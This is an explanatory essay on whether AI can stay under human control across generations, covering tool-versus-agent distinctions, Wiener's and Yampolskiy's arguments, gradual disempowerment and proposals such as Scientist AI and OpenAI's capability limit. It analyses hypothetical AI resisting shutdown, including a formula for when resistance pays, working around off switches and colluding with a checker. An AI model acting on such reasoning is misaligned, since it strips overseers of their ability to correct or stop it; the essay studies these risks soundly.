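# Can AI be kept as a tool for ever, and will people still understand later generations of it?

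## What it would mean to keep AI as a tool for ever

People build artificial intelligence (AI) to do work for them, and most plans for it assume that it will keep working on human terms however capable it becomes. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), long ago doubted that a machine could be both highly intelligent and wholly obedient. A newer worry is that each generation of AI may think in ways people are less able to follow. AI companies now raise such concerns too. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, warned in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that even if developers align an AI perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may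 also be beyond our control".

### Tools and agents

A tool is a system that answers or computes when someone asks and pursues no goals of its own in the world. A translation program, for example, translates a letter when a person pastes it in, then does nothing until the next one arrives. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions over time in pursuit of a goal. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent told to arrange an overseas holiday. The agent splits the job into parts, makes a plan and works through it, deciding many things its user may never have considered, such as which airport to use, which hotel to book and how long a stopover should be. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) describes the difference as one of reach, since a chat-based agent can operate outside the chat application.

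The line between a tool and an agent is blurry. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how directly the agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) adopts their account, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) stresses that generality comes in degrees. A smart thermostat has hardly any generality, yet it adjusts the heating unsupervised, and *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* counts it as an agent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary thermostat sets no goals of its own, because a person chose the temperature. Both descriptions are fair. A system can take a long series of unsupervised actions towards a goal that someone else gave it, so "it only does what we asked"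 is weaker reassurance than it sounds.

The same model can serve as a tool or an agent, which makes it harder to keep AI a tool. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), an agent's autonomy depends on how people configure the system, not on which programs and accounts it can reach; someone can set up a coding agent such as Claude Code to take many steps from a single instruction. A model is a tool when it waits for questions in a chat window, and an agent when it runs in a loop that feeds its output back to it and has permission to run commands. Keeping AI a tool would therefore largely mean restricting what people build around a model, and everyone with access to the model would have to follow those restrictions.

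### Stopping, correcting, directing

Control here means people's continuing ability to stop, correct and direct a system. Oversight is the part of control that involves knowing what the system does and judging whether it is acceptable.

People can keep one of these abilities and lose another. For example, a city might hand its traffic lights to an AI agent. In the first year, the engineers can stop the agent by switching it off and returning the lights to fixed timers. But they can't correct it, because when it gives one district too few green lights, each adjustment they try moves the unfairness elsewhere. Ten years later, they have better methods and can repair such faults within a day. But the timers have gone and traffic has doubled, so nobody dares to use the off switch, which still works but would leave ambulances stuck at every junction. The city can also lose the ability to direct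 the agent while it can still stop and correct it. If nobody at the city council still knows enough about traffic to say what the lights should aim for, the councillors will ask the system for options and pick whichever one it ranks highest.

No one controls everything at once. Chin and colleagues use the example of a delivery company, which controls whether parcels arrive on time but not how each driver handles the truck. They also cite Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which people must sometimes give up control of the details to keep control of the result. A manager who dictates each step of an expert's work will probably not get the solution the expert could have found. People who insist on approving every step an AI system takes face the same trade-off, and may end up with a system that follows instructions but isn't very useful.

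### Controlling a machine and getting what one wants

All this treats control as something people have over a machine. Chin and colleagues think that much of the writing on "loss of control" never defines control, and they start from people's goals instead. On their definition, people are in control when they set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and reliably achieve them. A farmer who cannot cook will go hungry even after an excellent harvest. Nobody controls the sunrise, however reliable it is, because it would come anyway.

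Control in this sense has four requirements. People must be able to set goals and change them. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They need enough capacity to handle whatever happens around them, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it. Finally, the goals of whoever or whatever does the work must not conflict with people's own goals.

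Either of the two can hold without the other. One example from Chin and colleagues is courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. Every system involved may have done what its user told it to, and the user could have switched it off, yet the court still finds it harder to establish what happened. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture that gives its author's views and not the company's, describes a larger case. If AI systems run a company better than people do, and human involvement only slows it down, then owners and managers have a strong incentive to hand over control. If that happens across an economy, people lose their say over commerce even though no machine has disobeyed.

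A passenger has no control over the pilot but still reaches the city she chose. So Chin and colleagues do not require people to control AI systems, as long as people can keep setting and reaching their own goals. The lecture also imagines machines that hold people in high regard and share their wealth with them. People in that world might live very well, but if they no longer chose its direction, they would not be in control under this definition.

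### How a language model comes to reason

Most of the systems in the dispute are language models, and people worry about following their thinking because of how they are made. Developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which are more or less random at first. They feed it text in short pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every point, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. An algorithm then works out what small change to each parameter would have made the actual next token more probable, and makes those changes. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens.

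The usual score for this stage is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it) )

where the sum runs over all N tokens of a test text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains it in plain words as a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI regards it as its closest approximation to a model's IQ and wants to use it, alongside other evaluations, to set the thresholds at which developers must show that they have enough safeguards. It needs the company of those other evaluations. Perplexity depends on the test text and on how one cuts it into tokens, and it measures prediction, not what a model will do with what it has learned.

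Further training turns the predictor into an assistant. People or other models grade its answers, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of answer that got good grades more likely. For problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and programming, developers also let the model write out intermediate reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it answers, and they reinforce whatever text led to correct results. Developers choose the texts, the tasks and the grading, but nobody writes the reasoning by hand. The method the model learns is stored in its parameters, and nobody can read it there as they would read the lines of an ordinary program.

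Developers have to find out what a system is like after they have built it. Alignment is the work of getting a system to behave in line with human intentions and values. Corrigibility is narrower. It is a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating its overseers. An agent that books the wrong hotel but stops when told to is corrigible but badly aligned. Anyone who wants permanent control would be worse off with an agent that chooses hotels well but works around its off switch because it is sure the user will like the holiday.

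People can look for signs of trouble in a model's chain of thought or in its network. The chain of thought is easy to read because it is mostly in human language, but training on correct answers does not guarantee that the written steps match the computation behind them. Interpretability research studies the network, explaining a model's behaviour from its internal computations. A system's monitorability is how far people can read its reasoning and intentions from either source. OpenAI holds that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, and would make monitorability the main test for passing its first threshold. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate,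 bargain with or blackmail*.

### What "for ever" adds

A generation is a model, or a family of models, that replaces an earlier one, and developers increasingly build each with the earlier one's help. Succession is the step from one generation to the next, in which goals and safeguards can be lost because they do not carry over automatically. Developers have to produce corrigibility, for example, again in each newly trained, more capable network and check again that it is there.

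Some already want to slow the step where one AI model helps build the next. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days in the same announcement. He also said that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but might soon be able to.

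Permanent control has to survive every one of these steps, and small risks add up. Suppose that control comes through each succession with a probability of 99%. After a hundred successions the chance that people still have it is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves each time, the chance never drops below about 98%, however many generations follow. "For ever" does not demand perfection at each step, then. It demands that the risk shrink quickly, which means that methods of control must improve faster than the systems become harder to control. (The sum also assumes that a loss is final. A lapse that people notice and repair would count for much less.)

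Keeping AI as a tool for ever would depend on developers as well as on methods, because every company would have to keep its safeguards in place. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It wants common standards partly so that companies don't fall behind their rivals by being cautious.

### When people cannot follow the reasoning

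Cognitive inaccessibility means that people cannot follow a system's reasoning. It has three grades, which affect oversight in quite different ways.

The mildest case is one of speed and volume, where each step would make sense to a person with time to read it, but nobody has that time. At 250 words a minute, a million words of reasoning takes about 67 hours to read, and many copies of an agent can write that much in minutes. Overseers then have to sample the material, set alarms, or get other AI systems to sift it, and they may find a fault only after it has done damage. Chin and colleagues give the example of a thermostat whose sensor works perfectly but measures the temperature only once a year, so the room is still freezing. Slowing the system down or adding readers would restore oversight here, but would make the work less efficient.

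Oversight is harder when an AI reasons with concepts that people lack but could learn. A medieval surveyor shown a page of calculus could check some of the arithmetic without seeing its point, but after a year or two of lessons he could follow the whole page. Overseers would similarly have to study before they could judge the AI's reasoning, so oversight would lag behind. If the AI teaches them, they depend on the honesty of the system they are supposed to be checking. The next generation of AI may also arrive before they finish learning. Only a few specialists may be able to follow the reasoning, and everyone else, including ministers and voters, would have to trust them.

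Some reasoning might also be impossible for humans to learn, just as a dog can't be taught to understand a mortgage. People disagree about whether such reasoning exists. If it does, people could judge only its results. That is often good enough, because people can test a bridge or play out a chess move without understanding how the designer or player came up with it. But judging by results doesn't help with a plan whose effects appear in thirty years, or one that people can try only once.

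Even then, humans would not automatically lose control. Chin and colleagues draw on a theorem by Conant and Ashby, which they take to mean that a good decision-maker needs a good model of whatever it is trying to manage. A rider has no access to a horse's mind but still has a usable model of what the horse will do. It is less clear how far overseers could rely on such a model of a system much cleverer than they are. They may also be unable to tell which grade of difficulty they are dealing with, because an argument nobody has had time to work through, one that needs new concepts and one that no human could ever grasp may all make no sense at first.

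### Four positions and five questions

Some people who follow Wiener think that a machine capable enough to do everything people want is too capable to remain their servant. Others would keep AI a tool, or at least limit how far it surpasses people, until people can show that they would control something stronger. More optimistic people expect each generation of AI to help people oversee the next through scalable oversight. These methods let a weaker overseer reliably judge a stronger system. Still others reject permanent control as the goal, either because people could live well without it or because they worry that control over others, unlike self-control, amounts to slavery, a concern that Chin and colleagues trace to Nyholm.

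They part on five questions:

1. Is control over a more capable system impossible in principle, or only difficult? A proof of impossibility would count against any plan for permanent control, but only if it covers the sort of control that people actually need.
2. Must some machine thought lie beyond human understanding, or could people learn to follow all of it, given time and good teaching?
3. How far has the thinking of AI systems already moved away from human thinking, as far as anyone can measure it?
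4. Can a weaker judge reliably check a stronger system? The hope of overseeing each generation with the help of the last depends on this more than on anything else.
5. Does oversight survive succession, when the models that help to check a new generation may have faults that nobody has found?

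## The case that a capable enough machine cannot be kept as a slave

Norbert Wiener made the case in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, which the journal *Science* printed the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Because machines had begun to learn, he rejected the belief, held by many at the time, that nothing could come out of a machine unless somebody had put it in, and that people would therefore always be able to interfere with whatever they built.

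Wiener's main example was a program that played draughts (checkers). The simplest kind scores each possible move by adding up factors like the pieces it would win and how freely the remaining pieces could then move, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and plays the highest-scoring move. Opponents find it rigid, and a trick that beats it once will beat it again. A learning program also stops from time to time to work out which weights would have best fitted the games it won, then plays on with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could clearly outplay its programmer.

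Wiener concluded that these programs had escaped the completely effective control of their makers. This is true only in a limited sense, because someone who loses at draughts to his own program can still switch it off. He gave two further arguments that being able to switch a machine off might not be enough.

### The slave who is too clever

Wiener took it for granted that slavery is cruel, but he thought that it also contradicts itself. An owner wants a slave intelligent enough to help with his work, and he wants the same slave to be subservient. Set out in steps, the argument is:

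1. People want a machine intelligent enough to do whatever they need.
2. They also want it to be completely subservient.
3. Complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.
4. So people cannot have the machine they want.

The argument depends on the third step, which Wiener supported with one example. He argued that a Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions rather than obeyed his wishes.

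Rome kept educated Greeks in slavery for centuries because their owners had the law and the army behind them, so the example doesn't show that a clever slave will escape. Intelligence doesn't guarantee power, at least when the gap in intelligence is no wider than it is between two people. But a clever servant can undermine his master's control without escaping. He may end up making the decisions because only he understands them, as Wiener's Greek did. He may also be useful only if he is free to depart from his orders, since a servant who follows every order to the letter will eventually follow a stupid one.

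### Understanding that comes too late

Wiener's other argument is about time, and it applies even if the machine is no cleverer than people. He allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but that understanding might come only after the machine has finished its task, or even generations later. Similarly, a driver who understands cars well will still hit a wall if he sees it too late. Wiener therefore wanted people's understanding of their machines to keep pace with what the machines could do.

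He compared the problem to ataxia. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, people may have a working off switch but not know until too late that they should use it. One of his examples was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner could go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsellable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

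Wiener worried more about war. A learning machine would have to practise on war games, because enough real wars to teach it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might learn to win on points with a strategy that the country would not survive. Wiener wrote that when people cannot intervene in time, they had better be sure that the purpose they have given the machine is the one they really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it".

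This argument is stronger than the one about slavery because it requires only a fast machine, a mistake in its instructions and effects that people cannot undo. It also suggests a remedy. The factory owner could have set a monthly limit on bottles, and a bank can hold large transfers for a day. But such safeguards slow the machine down, and speed is often why people bought it. So the argument shows that people may have to give up some of a machine's speed to control it, not that they cannot control it at all.

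### Rabbits, successors and Golem XIV

Wiener took his fear of machine rule from the English writer Samuel Butler. In 1863 Butler wrote a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name Cellarius. The letter, "Darwin Among the Machines" (reprinted in his *Canterbury Pieces*), describes machines as evolving like animals, except that usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. Butler thought people were creating their own successors by giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves.

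The machines Butler imagined have no ambition, greed or wish for revenge. They rule kindly, much as people look after horses and dogs, because they need people to feed, repair and build them. They gain power as more people spend their lives tending them. Butler proposed destroying every machine at once, and added that if this was already impossible, people's servitude had begun.

Butler may not have meant it. The letter grew into the chapters on machines in his novel *Erewhon*. In *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he assured Charles Darwin that he had only been showing how someone can defend an absurd proposition with a little ingenuity.

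In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing seriously suggested that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He thought that even then, humans ought to feel greatly humbled as a species.

The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War, was less sure that people would know how to keep control. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

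That proviso is demanding, because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, and they could trust its advice only if it was already docile. Good had opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because he thought international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by machines. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat found the note among papers that Good's assistant gave him, and quotes it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

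The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought that Good had not pursued the worst consequence of his idea. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He doubted that people could confine a mind that thought a million times faster than they did, since it would have about 19,000 years to think for every week that passed for them. He also expected that built-in rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones.

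The comparison with rabbits is weak because rabbits had no part in making people, whereas people do make AI. If rabbits had bred humans for a thousand generations to be kind to them, it would be harder to say which was the other's tool. But his point about competition doesn't depend on the comparison.

*Golem XIV*, by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, is fiction and therefore not evidence, but it adds the idea of generations. In the story, the American military builds a series of increasingly powerful strategic computers. The early models do their work, but the most advanced ones lose interest, abandon the task and eventually fall silent, without revolting or seizing anything. Lem's official website, Lem.pl, calls Golem's departure from the human world "inexplicable". It also reproduces the book's instructions to visitors, which tell them to remember that Golem has no personality or character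 in any sense people can intuitively grasp.

### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has turned the old suspicion that a capable enough machine cannot be controlled into an explicit claim. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) asks how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. He focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, but accepts that people can fully control a program as simple as one that plays noughts and crosses.

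He describes four kinds of control, using a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It stops at the gym, because it has concluded that the passenger could do with a workout.

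The further down the list, the more judgement the car uses and the less control the passenger has. Yampolskiy thinks safety and control trade off against each other. Under explicit control, the car carries out even foolish or malicious orders, and under delegated control, the passenger isn't in charge. The two types in between have some of both faults and guarantee neither safety nor control. He writes that humanity can be "protected or respected, but not both". Even so, in Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI*, he calls a balance between safety and control our best chance.

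He tries to prove that safe explicit control is impossible with the order "Disobey!". If the machine obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has not done as it was told. This shows that no machine can carry out every order a person could put into words. But no soldier can carry out that order either, and armies still control their soldiers. People don't need a machine to follow self-contradictory orders in order to stop, correct and direct it.

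The trade-off is a more serious problem, though it looks worse at the ends of the list than in the middle. When a car pulls over to the hard shoulder, its passenger loses very little safety or control. Yampolskiy requires 100% certainty of both, which passengers don't get from human taxi drivers. His worry is stronger when the machine has far more knowledge than its passenger, because the passenger then can't tell whether it is heading for a rest stop or the gym.

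In June 2024 he put the argument in a form that many more people heard. Keeping a superintelligence under control, in his words in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, would be like building "a perpetual safety machine", and just as impossible as perpetual motion. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to extract the premises from this and hundreds of other podcast conversations, and had two people check the results for a sample of thirty speakers. Shortened and put in order, Yampolskiy's argument is:

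1. AI systems will keep improving and will eventually modify themselves, in a world that contains malicious people.
2. To guarantee their safety permanently, people would have to write the most complex software ever without a single bug, and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more.
3. Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.
4. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, never gives complete certainty, especially for a program that rewrites itself.
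5. When the risk is to humanity's existence, there is no second chance.
6. So nobody can guarantee permanent safety.

The comparison with perpetual motion adds little to this argument. Physicists rule out perpetual motion because energy is conserved. Nobody has found a comparable law about control, although some proofs in computability theory limit what anyone can guarantee about programs in general. *Designing for perpetual control* offers a more useful version of the idea. A machine that keeps learning keeps changing itself, and perhaps only a tiny fraction of the changes open to it are safe. But developers don't choose changes at random, so the risk depends heavily on how well they can tell which ones are safe.

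The second premise is too demanding. Most software is full of bugs, and most of them do no great harm. People need to avoid only the bug that causes a disaster before anyone can repair it, so the argument depends mostly on the fifth premise. The AI researcher Yann LeCun rejects that premise. He expects AI to develop gradually, with countermeasures appearing after each breakthrough, as they have throughout history. Koçak and colleagues found that LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about the current technology and both regard human extinction as unacceptable. The two disagree about how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. Those are partly questions of fact, which experience with AI failures could help to settle.

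Even if every premise is true, it follows only that nobody can guarantee control, not that control will fail. Nobody can guarantee that a particular aeroplane will land, either. Over an unlimited future the difference shrinks, because even small risks can add up. Yampolskiy himself told Fridman that people can keep up "for a while" but not indefinitely. His argument is therefore much stronger against a promise to control AI for ever than against a plan to control it for the next twenty years.

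### What would the machine want?

The slave analogy fits machines badly as an account of why they would disobey. A captured slave had a home, a family and plans before his capture. Even someone born into slavery had ordinary human needs that his owner didn't give him and couldn't remove. A machine has no earlier life, and its aims come from its training, which need not make it want freedom.

More generally, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A very capable system might aim to cure malaria, win at draughts or do what its owner asks, and making it cleverer would not by itself make it want to be free. If that is right, the argument that a very intelligent system will rebel needs another premise about what the system wants. The computer scientists Everitt and Hutter, whom Yampolskiy quotes, reason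 from the same idea that because the designers decide the system's goals, its greater intelligence is no threat as long as it only strives to help people.

Training complicates this, because developers reward behaviour rather than writing in a goal. Language models also learn from human writing, which includes many stories about slaves who long for freedom and robots that turn on their makers. A model might pick up some of that pattern without ever having been a captive. That would still be an accidental effect of its training, not a result of its intelligence.

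Some philosophers dispute the thesis because they think a mind that really understood morality would be moved by it, so very intelligent beings would come to share some goals. That would not obviously help anyone who wanted a servant. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, also quoted by Yampolskiy, imagines a superintelligence that is the best analytical philosopher ever. It decides that conscious beings on this planet would be better off not existing, that humans can't see this because they are biased towards existing, and that the kind thing to do is to act on it. Its owners would be desperate to switch it off, even though it meant well and wasn't rebelling against them.

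### Trouble without resentment

A system can have a reason to resist even if it doesn't mind being a servant. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and Bostrom developed the idea now known as instrumental convergence, which is that very different final goals call for many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, keeping the final goal unchanged and gaining resources. For example, an agent can't cure malaria or collect stamps while it is switched off.

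A machine would not need feelings to resist being kept as a slave. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, gave homing missiles as an example of machines that behave as if they had motives. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) pointed to chess programs, which pursue a win without being conscious. The Singularity Institute, a research group on AI risk, dismissed robots that resent their low status as science fiction. It thought the more plausible danger was that machines would compete with people for the scarce resources that people need to survive.

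A small calculation shows the logic and one of its limits. Suppose that finishing its task is worth V to an agent, and that people will switch it off first with probability p. If it lets them, it can expect (1 − p)V. Suppose that it could instead try to prevent the shutdown at a cost c, that the attempt would succeed with probability q, and that failure would mean certain shutdown. It can then expect qV − c. Resisting is better only if

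q > (1 − p) + c/V

The formula has no term for resentment, and V can stand for stamps as well as for malaria. If the chance of shutdown is 10% and resisting takes almost no resources, resistance is worthwhile only if the agent is more than 90% sure of winning. A weak system would do as it was told, but a more capable one with the same goal would resist once its chance of winning, q, passed that threshold. Good behaviour in an early generation may therefore be poor evidence of how a later one will behave, even if the system's attitude to its work stays the same.

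The argument applies to an agent that plans ahead and values only its task. A tool that answers a question and stops has hardly anything to protect. Developers can also try to train an agent to value corrigibility, so that it would rather leave any task unfinished than resist correction. This answers the argument if the training works in each new generation.

The economist Joshua Gans, in a passage Yampolskiy quotes, sets out three conditions for a control problem. The AI must have different interests from the person who switches it on. It must want more resources than are held by agents no stronger than that person. It must also be more powerful than the person. If any of these conditions is missing, the problem he describes does not arise. An agent with modest needs has little reason to compete with anyone. The claim that almost any goal leads to a struggle for resources is therefore strongest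 for goals with no natural end, such as making as many stamps as possible, and much weaker for a task like booking a hotel in Lisbon.

The same reasoning gives a machine some cause to worry about its successors. Gans points out that an AI would face its own control problem if it switched on a more powerful one. Good made a similar point in 1962, when he wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to design a much better machine to replace it. His solution was to let the machine improve itself instead. This would serve the machine's interests, but people would still end up with something more powerful than the machine they started with.

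So instrumental convergence restores part of Wiener's case, because it gives some agents with open-ended goals a reason to resist once they are strong enough to win. But it doesn't show that every intelligent system will be such an agent, and developers have some influence over whether theirs is.

### The Greek slave and his master

In Wiener's own example, though, the Greek slave manages the household because he is good at it. He doesn't run away, and he need not have a secret plan of his own.

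Such a master might lose control without noticing. At first he asks the slave for advice and checks it. The advice is usually better than his own ideas, so he stops checking, and after a few years he couldn't check it if he tried. Like the city with its traffic lights, he has kept a power that he can't use without causing chaos. He could still sell the slave tomorrow, but he doesn't, because by the end of the week nobody would know who owed what to whom.

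Yampolskiy takes a description of the same process in a whole society from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, who murdered three people and injured 23 in a campaign against modern technology. In Kaczynski's account, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running become too complex for people to make, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. This happens without anyone handing over power or any machine seizing it. Butler had seen the beginnings of this process with steam engines in 1863.

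Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave this kind of loss its current name in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). A Roman owner at least needed slaves to do his work. Modern governments and companies similarly need people as workers, taxpayers and customers, so they have a reason to listen to what people want. If AI does most of the work, that reason gets weaker, even if nobody wishes people harm. People might keep all their formal rights while their decisions matter less and less. Vinge came close to this in his happiest version of the future, where unaltered people might be given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves".

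Butler wrote one of the best replies to this worry. In 1865 he sent the same newspaper a second article, in which he treated his earlier letter as another correspondent's mistake. He argued that machines are extra limbs rather than a rival species. People add them to their bodies as a monkey picks up a stick, and a railway train is a limb that many people share. On this view, someone who can't do without his machines is no more their servant than he is the servant of his own leg. Butler seems to have preferred this idea to the first, since he writes in *Erewhon* that it led him to a theory he believed to be "quite sound".

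Dependence alone isn't servitude. People in a large city depend on its sewers, but the sewers don't influence how they vote. Butler's comparison of a machine to a leg works less well for a system that ranks people's options, especially if they always take the top-ranked one, because a leg doesn't suggest where to go.

A household run by a slave may also suit the master. By Chin and colleagues' definition, he is still in control as long as he reaches his own goals, even if he doesn't understand the accounts. The danger is that he comes to want whatever is convenient for the slave to offer, or that he misses his goals and only the slave could tell him.

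He could guard against both by keeping the books himself for one month a year, but he would work slowly and make many mistakes. If his neighbours didn't do the same, they would probably get richer than he did, so he might give it up unless they all agreed to do it. Or he could buy a second Greek to check the first one's work, which would be quicker. But he would need some way of knowing that the second was honest and that the two were not colluding.

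## The case for keeping AI a tool or limiting how far it surpasses people

Several people have proposed building AI tools that make no plans of their own, rather than agents. They mostly accept that a capable enough agent would be hard or impossible to control, but they think people can stay in control if they choose carefully what to build. Even Yampolskiy favours narrow tools for specific problems such as protein folding, according to Viet Nam News (2026).

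### Maps and services

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for AI that works as a tool in a critique of the Singularity Institute, part of which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one without steering his car. If he dislikes that route, he can change the settings and look at another.

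Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as differing in one instruction. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool reports it to the user, along with its likely consequences and the other options that scored well. Neither of the tool's instructions is to maximise anything in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone, though it might misread a question and rank a bad option first. If more data would help, it could recommend collecting them and leave the decision to people.

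This works well when programmers write the two steps separately, as Karnofsky thought they could in most software. But nobody writes either step in a language model, and training may mix them together. The separation then depends only on what people connect the model to.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler extended the idea from one program to a whole economy. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed Comprehensive AI Services, in which people develop a growing range of systems that each do one kind of job. He offered this as an alternative to picturing very advanced AI as a single rational mind with its own goals. Lee (2021) explains in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* that each service has limits on its results, resources and time. For example, a service might translate a contract better than any human translator, within an hour and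 on a fixed amount of computing power. In a passage quoted in the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, Drexler included agents as one class of product but did not consider them necessary for progress.

The time limit helps with shutdown because an agent's reasons to resist depend on what it could achieve later, and a system gains little from staying on after its job ends. But someone or something has to combine the services. If a person does it, that person stays in charge but is probably the slowest part of the operation. If another service does it, with a large goal and permission to keep going until it succeeds, the collection as a whole is an agent, even though every part of it has limits.

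### A scientist that never acts

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes training a system to have no goals of its own. He and his colleagues described this system, which they call Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and he founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, the same year to build it. One part, the world model, would generate theories to explain observations, and the other would use those theories to answer questions.

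Developers train most language models to imitate people and then to please them. Scientist AI would instead try to explain the world, including why people write what they write. For example, it would treat a thousand web pages praising a quack remedy as good evidence that somebody is selling the remedy, but only weak evidence that it works.

The system would also keep several theories in play and weight each one by its probability:

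P(answer | data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory)

Suppose one theory of how a drug works has a probability of 70% and implies that the drug is 99% likely to be safe. A rival theory has a probability of 30% and implies that the drug is only 60% likely to be safe. A system that used only the more probable theory would report 99%. Weighting both theories by their probabilities gives about 87%, which might persuade a doctor to run another trial. Bengio and his colleagues would use similar estimates as a guardrail on agents that other people build, blocking any proposed action whose estimated probability of harm was above some threshold.

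Such estimates can be badly wrong if the system never generated the right theory. A user could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best serve some goal and having another program carry out the answers. So a system without goals removes the danger of a machine with plans of its own, but safety still depends heavily on who has access to it.

### Keeping three properties apart

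In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes legal limits on what AI developers can build. He treats artificial general intelligence as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would still allow systems with one or two of these. A self-driving car, for example, is highly autonomous but can't prepare a tax return, and a protein-folding program can be highly intelligent but can't answer legal questions. He thinks the combination of all three makes humans so effective and would let AI replace them outright.

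Aguirre wants governments to measure the computing power used to train and run AI, and to set hard caps on both uses. The cap on training would keep systems from becoming too powerful, and the cap on running them would keep them from operating too fast. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so he thinks governments could enforce the caps through those companies. Developers who still combined all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would be legally protected from strict liability.

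He doesn't insist that AI remain a tool for ever. People might eventually choose to build something more independent, but only once they have the science and institutions to do it safely, and he wants humanity as a whole to make that decision.

Autonomy is the hardest of the three to police, because anyone can add it to a finished chat model by running the model in a loop. Caps on computing power avoid this problem, since they limit the model itself. But developers keep learning to get more out of the same amount of computing, so a fixed cap would allow stronger models over time.

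### OpenAI's movable limit

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 would limit how capable AI becomes rather than the inputs used to build it. The reason given is that people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding, even if it is perfectly aligned. This goes further than the usual worry about machines with bad goals, because even a well-meaning system could leave people with nothing to do but agree to its suggestions.

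The limit would be relative to people, so it could be raised if developers became more confident in their safety, security and alignment methods, or if people became more capable. OpenAI does not explain how much more capable it expects people to become. Altman wrote that he expected monitorability and alignment to hold progress back at first, and that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it was comfortable with AI becoming. In a post that NDTV Profit (2026) printed in full, he admitted that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

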